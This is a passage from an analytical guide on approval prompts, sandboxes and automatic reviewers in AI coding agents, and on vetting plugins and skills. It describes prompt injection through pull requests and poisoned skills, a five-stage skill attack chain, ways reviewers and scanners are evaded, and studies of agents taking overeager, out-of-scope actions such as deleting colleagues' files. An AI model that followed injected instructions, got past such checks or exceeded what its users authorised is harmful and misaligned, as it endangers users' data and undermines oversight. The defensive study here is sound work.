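| Hermes, off | Nearly everything | Refuses a short list of catastrophic commands and any the user has denied |

Each trigger has a weakness. Claude Code's manual mode produces the most requests, which makes approval fatigue more likely. Hermes does not prompt for approval of dangerous actions that are missing from its list. Codex allows harmful edits inside the project without a prompt because they stay within the sandbox.

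Codex's stricter "untrusted" policy required approval for commands that change things, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired it in version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, tested the next version and found that Codex refuses to start with the old setting, so users can't mistakenly rely on it. Vaughan suggests replacing it with rules that require approval for particular commands, such as commits and pushes.

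### What unattended modes skip

When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer its requests, so the cautious design treats every unanswered request as a refusal. Claude Code does this in "don't ask" mode and in scripted runs in manual mode. Hermes's scheduled jobs also refuse flagged commands by default, except those on the permanent allowlist, but a setting can make them approve everything. If Codex is set never to ask, it does what it can inside the sandbox.

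The other design skips approval prompts. Claude Code's bypass mode does this, but it still follows deny and ask rules, and by default it asks before deleting certain critical folders, such as the home folder. In a terminal, it refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments and states that it offers no protection against prompt injection. Full access in Codex removes both the prompts and the sandbox, so running it in a container or VM is even more important.

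Hermes skips its dangerous-command checks when commands run in a container, on the grounds that they can't harm the host there. This is reasonable for the files on the laptop, but if the container holds the developer's cloud token, a command inside it can delete the company's database without anyone's approval. Turning off approval inside an isolated environment is safe only if the environment contains no important credentials.

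### Eleven actions on the laptop

The table applies the guidance's criteria to the developer's laptop in a case where she is reviewing a stranger's pull request, commands run in a sandbox limited to the project folder, and she has connected her email. The classes are judgement calls, and another developer might classify one or two rows differently.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can she undo it? | Class |
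|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Low; the model's provider receives the text | No, but she accepted this when she chose the tool | Run |
| Edit a source file | Low, if she reviews the change | Yes, through version control | Run |
| Run the tests in the sandbox | Low while the sandbox holds | Mostly | Run |
| Change an instruction or settings file | High; it affects later sessions | Yes, if she notices | Ask every time |
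| Connect to a new website | Moderate to high; data may leave | Not once data has left | Ask for each site |
| Post a review comment | Moderate; the stranger can read it | Partly; someone may read it before she deletes it | Ask every time |
| Push code | Moderate to high; it may start a deployment | The code, yes; a published secret, no | Ask every time |
| Send an email | Moderate to high, depending on the recipient | No | Ask every time |
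| Install a plugin | High; its scripts may run with her permissions | Partly; removal doesn't reverse what they did | Ask every time |
| Read the SSH key | High; it opens other computers | Only by replacing the key | Refuse |
| Delete a company database | Very high | Perhaps, from a backup | Refuse |

The table omits likelihood because it changes during a session. Before the agent reads the stranger's pull request, an odd action is probably a mistake. Afterwards, it may result from the stranger's instructions, so the developer has more reason to examine every later request. She might reasonably approve pushes for a whole session when working alone on her own code, but not in this session.

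Writes to instruction files fall into a stricter approval class than writes to source files because a harness follows the instructions in them in later sessions. Claude Code has a list of protected paths for this reason, and allow rules in settings files cannot pre-approve writes to those paths. The list covers many settings files but doesn't include CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so a developer who wants to approve changes to those two has to add a rule.

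Anthropic classifies pushes more leniently. By default, auto mode's classifier allows a push to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including main, if the contents pass its other checks. It blocks forced pushes, which can overwrite other people's work. These defaults suit a personal project with no automatic deployment, but an ask rule is safer in a company where a push to main updates a live service.

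For email, the natural division is between reading and sending. OpenAI similarly lets users set ChatGPT to ask before all access to connected apps, or to read freely and ask before making changes.

The last two actions are refused because the review never needs them, and a prompt would only create a chance to approve them by mistake. Hermes likewise blocks its file tools from writing to some credential files and doesn't prompt for approval. The joint guidance is less strict about databases and would let an agent delete critical records with a person's approval. A company that uses an agent to manage databases would need that option, but the developer can delete a database by hand.

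Under this scheme, an ordinary review would produce perhaps two or three requests, for posting the comments and for any unfamiliar site.

### When harmless steps add up

Suppose the developer asks the agent to add a test for a bug in an open-source project. The agent reads a configuration file and copies some values from it, including a password, into the new test. It runs the test, commits the change and asks for approval to push. The developer expects a new test, so she approves, and the push makes the password public.

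No attacker was involved, and nothing before the push would have looked alarming in a permission request. The joint guidance warns that agents may chain actions in unexpected ways and turn small errors into serious ones. If the developer had approved every step separately, she would probably still have missed the problem, because each of the five requests would have shown only its own step.

Harnesses do better to ask for approval at the step where an effect leaves the laptop or becomes permanent, and to show everything that has accumulated since the last check. For a push, that means showing the complete set of changes. Claude Code's classifier similarly checks the contents of a push as well as the command. One of its rules covers changes that would send out secrets only later, when somebody runs the code.

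Permissions can add up in the same way. Permission to edit the tests and permission to run them look modest separately, but together they let the agent run any code it writes. Rewording the approval request can't fix this, so the tests should run in a sandbox. Similarly, when a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code and keeps the narrow ones.

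Harmful repetition is harder to catch because each action would produce the same approval request. For example, two hundred emails to a customer may be a problem even if one is fine. Hermes partly addresses this for spending by letting users set a limit for an MCP server. It then asks for approval before any call that would take the conversation's spending over the limit, even when other approvals are off. A running total of deleted files or sent messages would be useful for the same reason.

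Approving a plan first, as Claude Code's plan mode allows, lets the developer see the whole sequence of steps. This would help with the password only if the plan mentioned copying values from the configuration file. The agent may also depart from the plan as it learns more, so she would still want to see the push.

### What a request must show

A person can consent only to what the request tells them. For consent to be informed, the request needs to show four things:

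- **The exact action.** This is the full command, or the full text of the message, as the harness will carry it out. A plain-language summary helps, but an agent under an attacker's influence could supply a misleading one.
- **The target.** The request should name the folder, branch, account or recipient, and anyone else the action affects.
- **The data leaving.** The user needs to know what will be sent and who will be able to read it.
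- **Whether it can be undone.** If it can, the request should say how, and whether the user or somebody else would have to do it.

The example prompts that Anthropic and Nous Research publish cover the first item and part of the second. Claude Code shows the command with a description, and Hermes shows it with a danger label, such as "recursive delete". Neither shows what the target contains or whether another copy exists. The developer who approved the deletion of her only copy of a month's work could have read the folder's name in either prompt and still said yes. A warning that the folder held recent files with no backup might have stopped her.

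Claude Code already checks for uncommitted work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to its classifier. The same information would help a person decide whether to approve the command.

Information about whether an action can be undone is less dependable when it comes from the tool. OpenAI states that Codex always requires approval for an app or MCP call if the tool's author has marked the tool as destructive. This works when authors are honest and careful, but Codex may not ask for approval if the author left out the mark.

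The approval should also apply only to what the user saw. Claude Code can refuse an action if a hook has changed it since the classifier reviewed it. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow. In auto mode, typing into the conversation that Claude may force-push has no effect unless the user names the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one action.

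Informative approval requests also matter for responsibility. Under the joint guidance, organisations should assign responsibility for an agent's errors, and it is hard to justify blaming an employee who approved a vague request. In the gym case, the user would probably have approved a request to "update the booking". A request to remove another customer from the waiting list, with a warning that the agent could not restore their place, would have given the user a reason to refuse.

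## How well approval works, and what automatic review adds

Even an informative permission request protects users only if they read it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

### What an approval rate can show

Approval rates this high don't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those two and approve the other 998, a rate of 99.8%. Someone who approves 93% would refuse 70 requests but could still approve both harmful ones. Judging how well people review requires knowing what share of harmful requests they approve, and that figure is missing.

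The overall approval rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches actions it should refuse. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests at OpenAI, more than Claude Code's users approve. In tests it still refused about 90% of overeager actions, those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

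The rate also leaves out every action that produced no approval request, so the users with the loosest settings barely affect it. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This gap is only weak evidence about their attention to danger, since people often reject a plan because they prefer another design.

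Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users seem to watch the agent's general direction instead of checking each step. This works when an agent slowly drifts off task, but not when it takes a quick, irreversible action such as sending an email.

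### How often people catch a harmful request

The largest study to measure how often people refuse dangerous permission requests is Anthropic's own. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

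Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue explains the decline, but not why testers missed most of the commands even when they were fresh.

The study probably understates how careful people are with their own machines. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would not harm them, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. But even if developers on their own laptops caught three times as many such commands, they would miss more than half.

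People did better in a study with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. They approved 88% of requests to phone the airport and confirm a flight, 35% of requests to read private messages, and 21% of requests to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

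Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the phone call. The requests were also in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, so participants had frequent reason to be suspicious. It is harder for a developer to spot one harmful request among hundreds of routine ones.

Survey evidence suggests that even developers who review code carefully often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not,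 even after the researchers controlled for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code, however, were more careful with several of the most dangerous types of action.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, which is a reason to be cautious about any harness that proposes permanent permissions based on past answers.

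Reading a request is also not enough if it doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. People may also not notice that they lack the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they missed hidden defects because they never made the one check that would have exposed them. They were about as confident when they missed defects as when they caught them.

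### Fewer requests

A sandbox reduces the number of requests because the harness can let a command run without approval if the command can't reach anything important. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, which would reduce the 1,000 requests in the earlier example to 160. If both harmful requests involve leaving the sandbox, they are now 2 in 160, and the user has more time to review each request. But if the harmful action is an edit inside the project, the user no longer sees a request for it.

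It is less certain that people judge better when they see fewer requests. In a second group of Yan's study, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, so they did no better than the people who judged all 18.

A third group wrote its own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were still asked about most decisions as they came up, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The sessions averaged about eleven minutes, so the results may be weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. But they suggest that cutting the number of requests won't by itself make an inattentive reviewer a good one.

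### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews actions

Automatic review uses a model instead of the user to approve or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains one such design. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and most other actions, but not reads or ordinary edits inside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. Without this information, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the number came from a search or a guess.

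More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing reviews or interfering with other people's work. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude from granting a role with full administrative control.

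The decision has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
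| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions in the test (17%), and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, the user may have asked Claude to clean up a pull request without mentioning a forced push.

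When harmful actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate is low. If two of 1,000 actions were harmful, auto mode would block about four harmless actions and one or two harmful ones. These false alarms are tolerable because a block doesn't end the session. The agent is told the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is available.

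Anthropic called the 17% an improvement for people who had been skipping permission requests, but arguably worse for anyone who checked every action carefully. Its newer study suggests that few people check that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed.

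Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done so to suit the task. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

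### Auto-review in Codex

Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether an action may leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted a user under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

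Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. OpenAI's testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross a boundary.

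Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The reviewers account for only part of that difference, because most of the Claude models' resistance came from the models themselves. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attacks on them succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 19.03% with full access, which removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

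Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

### When the user has not stated the limits

Independent tests have produced much worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a system shared with colleagues. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier never reviews, but it also allowed 70.3% of the actions it did review. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks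 put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three harnesses. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products because each reviewer judged a different set of actions, and Claude Code's reviewer judged only 24.

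Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers added a sentence limiting the task to the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same action.

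Across all three harnesses, adding a sentence that stated the limits cut the approval rate for out-of-scope actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. It also reduced how often legitimate actions were blocked. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so a real user's version would be less complete. Even so, the developer could start her review by saying that the agent may read the project and run its tests, but may not push, post or change anything else. This takes a few seconds and gives both the agent and the reviewer definite limits to check actions against.

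A reviewer can also miss harm because a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of its effects. In one case, auto mode allowed a deployment tool the user had asked for, which then overwrote source code. The report would have shown the change. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, so approval requests to people could probably include a similar report too.

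The results so far are easier to compare side by side, although the tests differ too much to put the reviewers in order.

| Reviewer | What it judged | Harmful or out-of-scope actions allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 86.4% | Anthropic |
| People outside the software industry | Seven overreaching actions in plain language | 40.3% | Yan |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The commands shown to the paid testers | 11% | Anthropic |
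| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Three automatic reviewers | Ambiguous tasks | 54% to 93% | Yang and colleagues |
| The same three | Recorded actions from those tasks, with limits stated | 8% to 26% | Yang and colleagues |

### Who should authorise a consequential action

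One view is that only a person can authorise a consequential action. A classifier can estimate what the developer wants, but it can't grant permission she hasn't given or be held accountable by her employer for a deleted database. The Frontier Model Forum calls human oversight a core safeguard because confirmation can stop an error before it spreads, whether caused by bad reasoning, a misunderstanding or an attacker. Yang and colleagues' findings partly support this view, since the automatic reviewers failed mostly where the user had information the reviewers lacked.

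The opposing view is that frequent requests wear down the attention they depend on, so people should judge only a few actions and firm limits should handle the rest. The Forum itself worries that requests that people click through create an "illusion of oversight". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. They would still keep a human overseer, but ask developers to build in deliberate pauses and employers to rotate the work and train people to recognise fatigue.

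Even Anthropic, which has done the most to replace routine approvals, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The two sides disagree about medium-risk actions, such as installing a package or contacting a new website. Nous Research suggests switching Hermes to manual approval on a work machine so that the user sees every flagged command. Anthropic's data suggests that human review adds little to automatic review, at least for spotting obviously dangerous commands. Combining the testers' refusals with auto mode's would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

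For that job, automatic review looks clearly better than a person clicking through prompts. A person adds more when the decision depends on what she wants, such as whether to send a particular email to a customer today, because no classifier can determine that from the text of a command. It makes sense to save her attention for those decisions.

Neither human nor automatic review replaces firm limits on what an agent can do. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, the user had pasted in the harmful request, so checking the user's intent gave no reason to block it. Willison draws a similar conclusion about prompt injection and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

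### Users who cannot read shell commands

An office worker who can't read a shell command can respond to a permission request only by trusting the agent or stopping work. This is why Claude Cowork has an always-on VM.

Such users can still judge consequences. Participants in Yan's study knew what it meant to post publicly or spend $25 on an airport lounge, and they refused most of the requests that mattered to their privacy. A harness for general use should therefore ask users to approve sending, spending, deleting and sharing, and leave commands to a sandbox and an automatic reviewer. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends automatic review to many people who don't write code.

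### Many agents at once

If a developer runs five agents and each asks for approval 20 times an hour, she gets a request every 36 seconds, usually about work she wasn't watching. Anthropic thinks supervision that relies on a person noticing when an agent goes off track is much less likely to work with several agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

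Automatic review scales better, but when a main agent delegates work to a helper agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it asks for can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. The classifier checks the helper's actions again before the results go back, and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

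A team also has to decide who answers the requests that remain. If any of six colleagues can approve a database change, each may assume that another has reviewed it. The request should go to one named person who knows the database and isn't supervising several other agents at the time.

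## Vetting plugins and skills

A permission request usually concerns one action, but a request to install a plugin concerns everything the plugin may do afterwards, including in future sessions and on tasks the developer hasn't thought of yet. She can't judge all that from the plugin's name in an approval prompt, so most of the checking has to happen before she installs anything.

### What a skill or plugin contains

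Suppose the developer finds a skill advertised as improving code reviews. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a name and a short description at the top, followed by the instructions. Anthropic introduced this format in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Several dozen agent products now support it, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

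Anthropic's *Plugins reference* also lists helper agents and a manifest (a small file that describes the package) as parts of a plugin. The parts differ in what triggers them.

| Part | What sets it off | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The agent loads them when the task seems to match | The agent follows hostile ones with all its tools |
| Scripts | The agent runs them because the instructions tell it to | They have the user's permissions |
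| Hooks | The harness runs them at set moments | They run whether or not the model would have agreed |
| MCP servers | The harness starts them or connects to them | They are separate programs with their own access |
| Dependencies | A script or the agent downloads them | Nobody reviewed them along with the plugin |

As with an ordinary program, a user's initial consent to a skill usually covers everything it does afterward. Li and colleagues compare this with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Plugins ran on the provider's servers and could perform only the operations listed in their manifest. Users enabled them for one conversation at a time, and every plugin was reviewed before publication. Few people wrote or used them. Skills are far easier to write and can do far more, largely because their format dropped those limits.

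In a December 2025 demonstration, security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open connections without another prompt. How much one approval covers depends on the harness. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on isolation.

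### From publication to lasting access

Microsoft's February 2026 post on OpenClaw follows a poisoned skill through five stages:

1. An attacker publishes the skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and promotes it.
2. A developer installs it because it looks useful, or the agent installs it without asking.
3. The skill reaches the agent's stored tokens, settings and transcripts.
4. The attacker uses those credentials through the normal interfaces of the victim's services.
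5. The attacker makes the access last, for example with a scheduled task or a newly authorised app.

Vetting works at the second stage. After that, the developer depends on the limits she has already placed on the agent's access to files, the network and credentials. At the second stage, the agent can also find and install a skill itself, before she has a chance to vet it. This is a good reason to keep requiring approval for every installation.

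### How common malicious skills are

Published figures for flawed or malicious skills range from 0.16% to more than a third of all skills, mainly because they count different things. Secondary accounts often merge flaws, such as careless handling of a password, with malware, such as a skill that sends the password to its author.

This confusion usually involves ToxicSkills, a technical report by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Snyk. They scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February 2026, then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. That figure is a minimum, since they did not have time to check everything the scanner had flagged. The scan found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills, many of which were only careless. The headline of Snyk's announcement (2026) nevertheless calls them "1467 Malicious Payloads", which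 probably explains why the larger number is repeated as a count of malware.

ClawHavoc, the best-known campaign, spread through ClawHub in February 2026. It used fake productivity skills to deliver infostealers, programs that collect passwords and keys. Penligent reports that the security firm Koi scanned 2,857 skills and identified 341 as malicious. The Chinese security company Antiy gives a higher figure of 1,184. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes this as the number of malicious skills that have ever appeared on ClawHub, while Li and colleagues attribute all 1,184 to one coordinated campaign. The first reading seems safer, because attackers outside ClawHavoc were also using the registry.

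The most careful count of malicious skills is also the lowest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 suspects. They ran every suspect in an isolated container with fake credentials and flagged 762 for review. Two researchers independently reviewed each flagged skill and confirmed 157 as malicious.

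| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malware confirmed by running and reading it | 157 (0.16%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malware confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi, as Penligent reports it | 2,857 | Skills that Koi identified as malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
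| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one issue | 1,467 (36.8%) |

Liu and colleagues' count of 157 is also a lower bound. They examined a tenth of the unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks that took several sessions to appear. If that rate held across all the unconfirmed suspects, it would add about 80 to the count. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that did not fire during the one-minute test, and nobody knows what most of those would have done.

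A few attackers produce much of the malware, so the rates can change quickly. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of Liu and colleagues' confirmed cases, and Snyk found one that had generated more than 40 skills from the same pattern. Attackers were also targeting ClawHub with a campaign when Snyk and Koi examined it, which may explain much of the gap between their rates and the 0.16%. Even a low rate can mean many victims. Li and colleagues report that a campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted, and that it collected SSH keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

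### Identifying the publisher

Vetting a skill starts with establishing who wrote it, and a familiar name on the listing is poor evidence of that. The actor behind more than half of Liu and colleagues' cases used a template to impersonate known brands. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension for the code editor Cursor that used Claude Code's name and gave its makers lasting remote access to the computer. A developer who wants a company's plugin is safer following a link from that company's own website than searching a marketplace.

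A skill's popularity is slightly better evidence of its safety than its name. Snyk found critical issues in none of the 100 most-used skills on the registry skills.sh, but in 13.4% of all skills on ClawHub. However, its researchers also saw malicious skills with high download counts, and they warn that publishers can inflate those counts. The security company AIR tested this by publishing its own malicious skill. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the skill spread until the company controlled more than 26,000 agents.

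Even a publisher with a good record may no longer control the code. Another AIR study found that attackers could take over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and has an interest in such findings, but developers can check for this risk for free. Before installing a skill, they can see whether its repository has recently changed owners and whether the people who built the skill still maintain it.

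### Reading the instructions and the code

Most of the harmful material in malicious skills is in the prose. Liu and colleagues found 632 weaknesses in the 157 malicious skills they examined, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. Someone who can't program can therefore do a useful part of the review. They need to open the raw file, because a formatted web page may not display comments or invisible characters, and attackers have put instructions in both.

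A plugin or skill that requires installing something else first deserves the most suspicion. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection built for testing scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories. In 607 of them, the promised task depended on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install. A code-review skill, for example, has little reason to need a program from an unfamiliar site. Snyk's other warning signs include disguised or encoded text, password-protected archives and instructions to turn off security features. Reviewers should immediately reject any plugin or skill that contains an instruction to keep something from the user.

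A skill's name and size don't help in judging whether it is safe. In Liu and colleagues' sample, a skill called math-calculator opened the computer to remote control, and one for handling email secretly copied every message to an attacker. The length of SKILL.md had no relationship with the number of weaknesses in the skill.

Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 did something that a reader could not have inferred from the description, so the developer has to read the scripts too. If she can't follow a script, or the skill fetches part of its code from elsewhere, she hasn't really reviewed the skill. She also shouldn't ask her usual agent to review it with its tools switched on, because an agent with access to her files would then be reading an attacker's instructions.

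### Comparing access with purpose

The next check is whether the skill can reach more than its job requires. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin builders to request only the access they need. A code-review skill needs to read the project and perhaps run its tests. If it also reads login tokens or contacts a server, the developer should find out why.

Skills rarely provide a reliable list to check against. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings of moderately popular skills from ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August 2026, and inferred what each skill could do from its complete bundle.

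| Capability | Share of listings with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Contacting the network | 31% |
| Reaching credentials | 13% |

Authors can list tools in a field called allowed-tools. In at least one major harness, this field removes permission prompts for the listed tools but leaves every other tool available, so its name can mislead developers into reading it as a limit. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what their bundle could do (88% on ClawHub). Authors also cannot use the field to declare access to credentials.

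Even benign skills can add to the developer's risk. Most of these skills are presumably benign, and a capability alone is not evidence of bad intent. But Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills bring in third-party content, such as forum posts, which can expose the agent to indirect prompt injection.

### What scanners catch

Scanners look for known malicious patterns, ask a language model to judge the text, or do both. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses 530 patterns to pick out suspicious passages and a model to judge only those. On a test set of 1,650 skill files, 9.1% of them malicious, it caught 76.9% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Two older tools, SkillScanner and ClawVet, wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the harmless files, respectively.

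As with Claude Code's auto mode, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. If SkillGate performed equally well on 100,000 skills and 160 of them were malicious, roughly Liu and colleagues' rate, it would catch 123 and miss 37. It would also flag about 1,130 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. At Snyk's rate of 1.9%, more than half of the alarms would be real. At either rate, a person would still have to review the flagged skills.

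The test also assumes an attacker who doesn't know about SkillGate. Malware authors can run public scanners on their own skills and revise the skills until the scanners flag nothing, so the detection rate may well be lower in practice.

Snyk reports better results. Its critical-level detectors caught between 90% and 100% of its 76 confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 popular ones. But its researchers found the 76 by checking skills their scanner had already flagged. A skill that the scanner missed entirely had little chance of entering the test, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how much malware the detectors overlook.

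Pandey and colleagues looked for missed threats by reading every file in 140 listings drawn at random from those their own scan had classified as benign. They found none, which puts the likely miss rate among benign verdicts below about 2.1%. That is reassuring for a single installation, but across some 6,000 listings, a rate near that limit could still mean more than a hundred missed threats.

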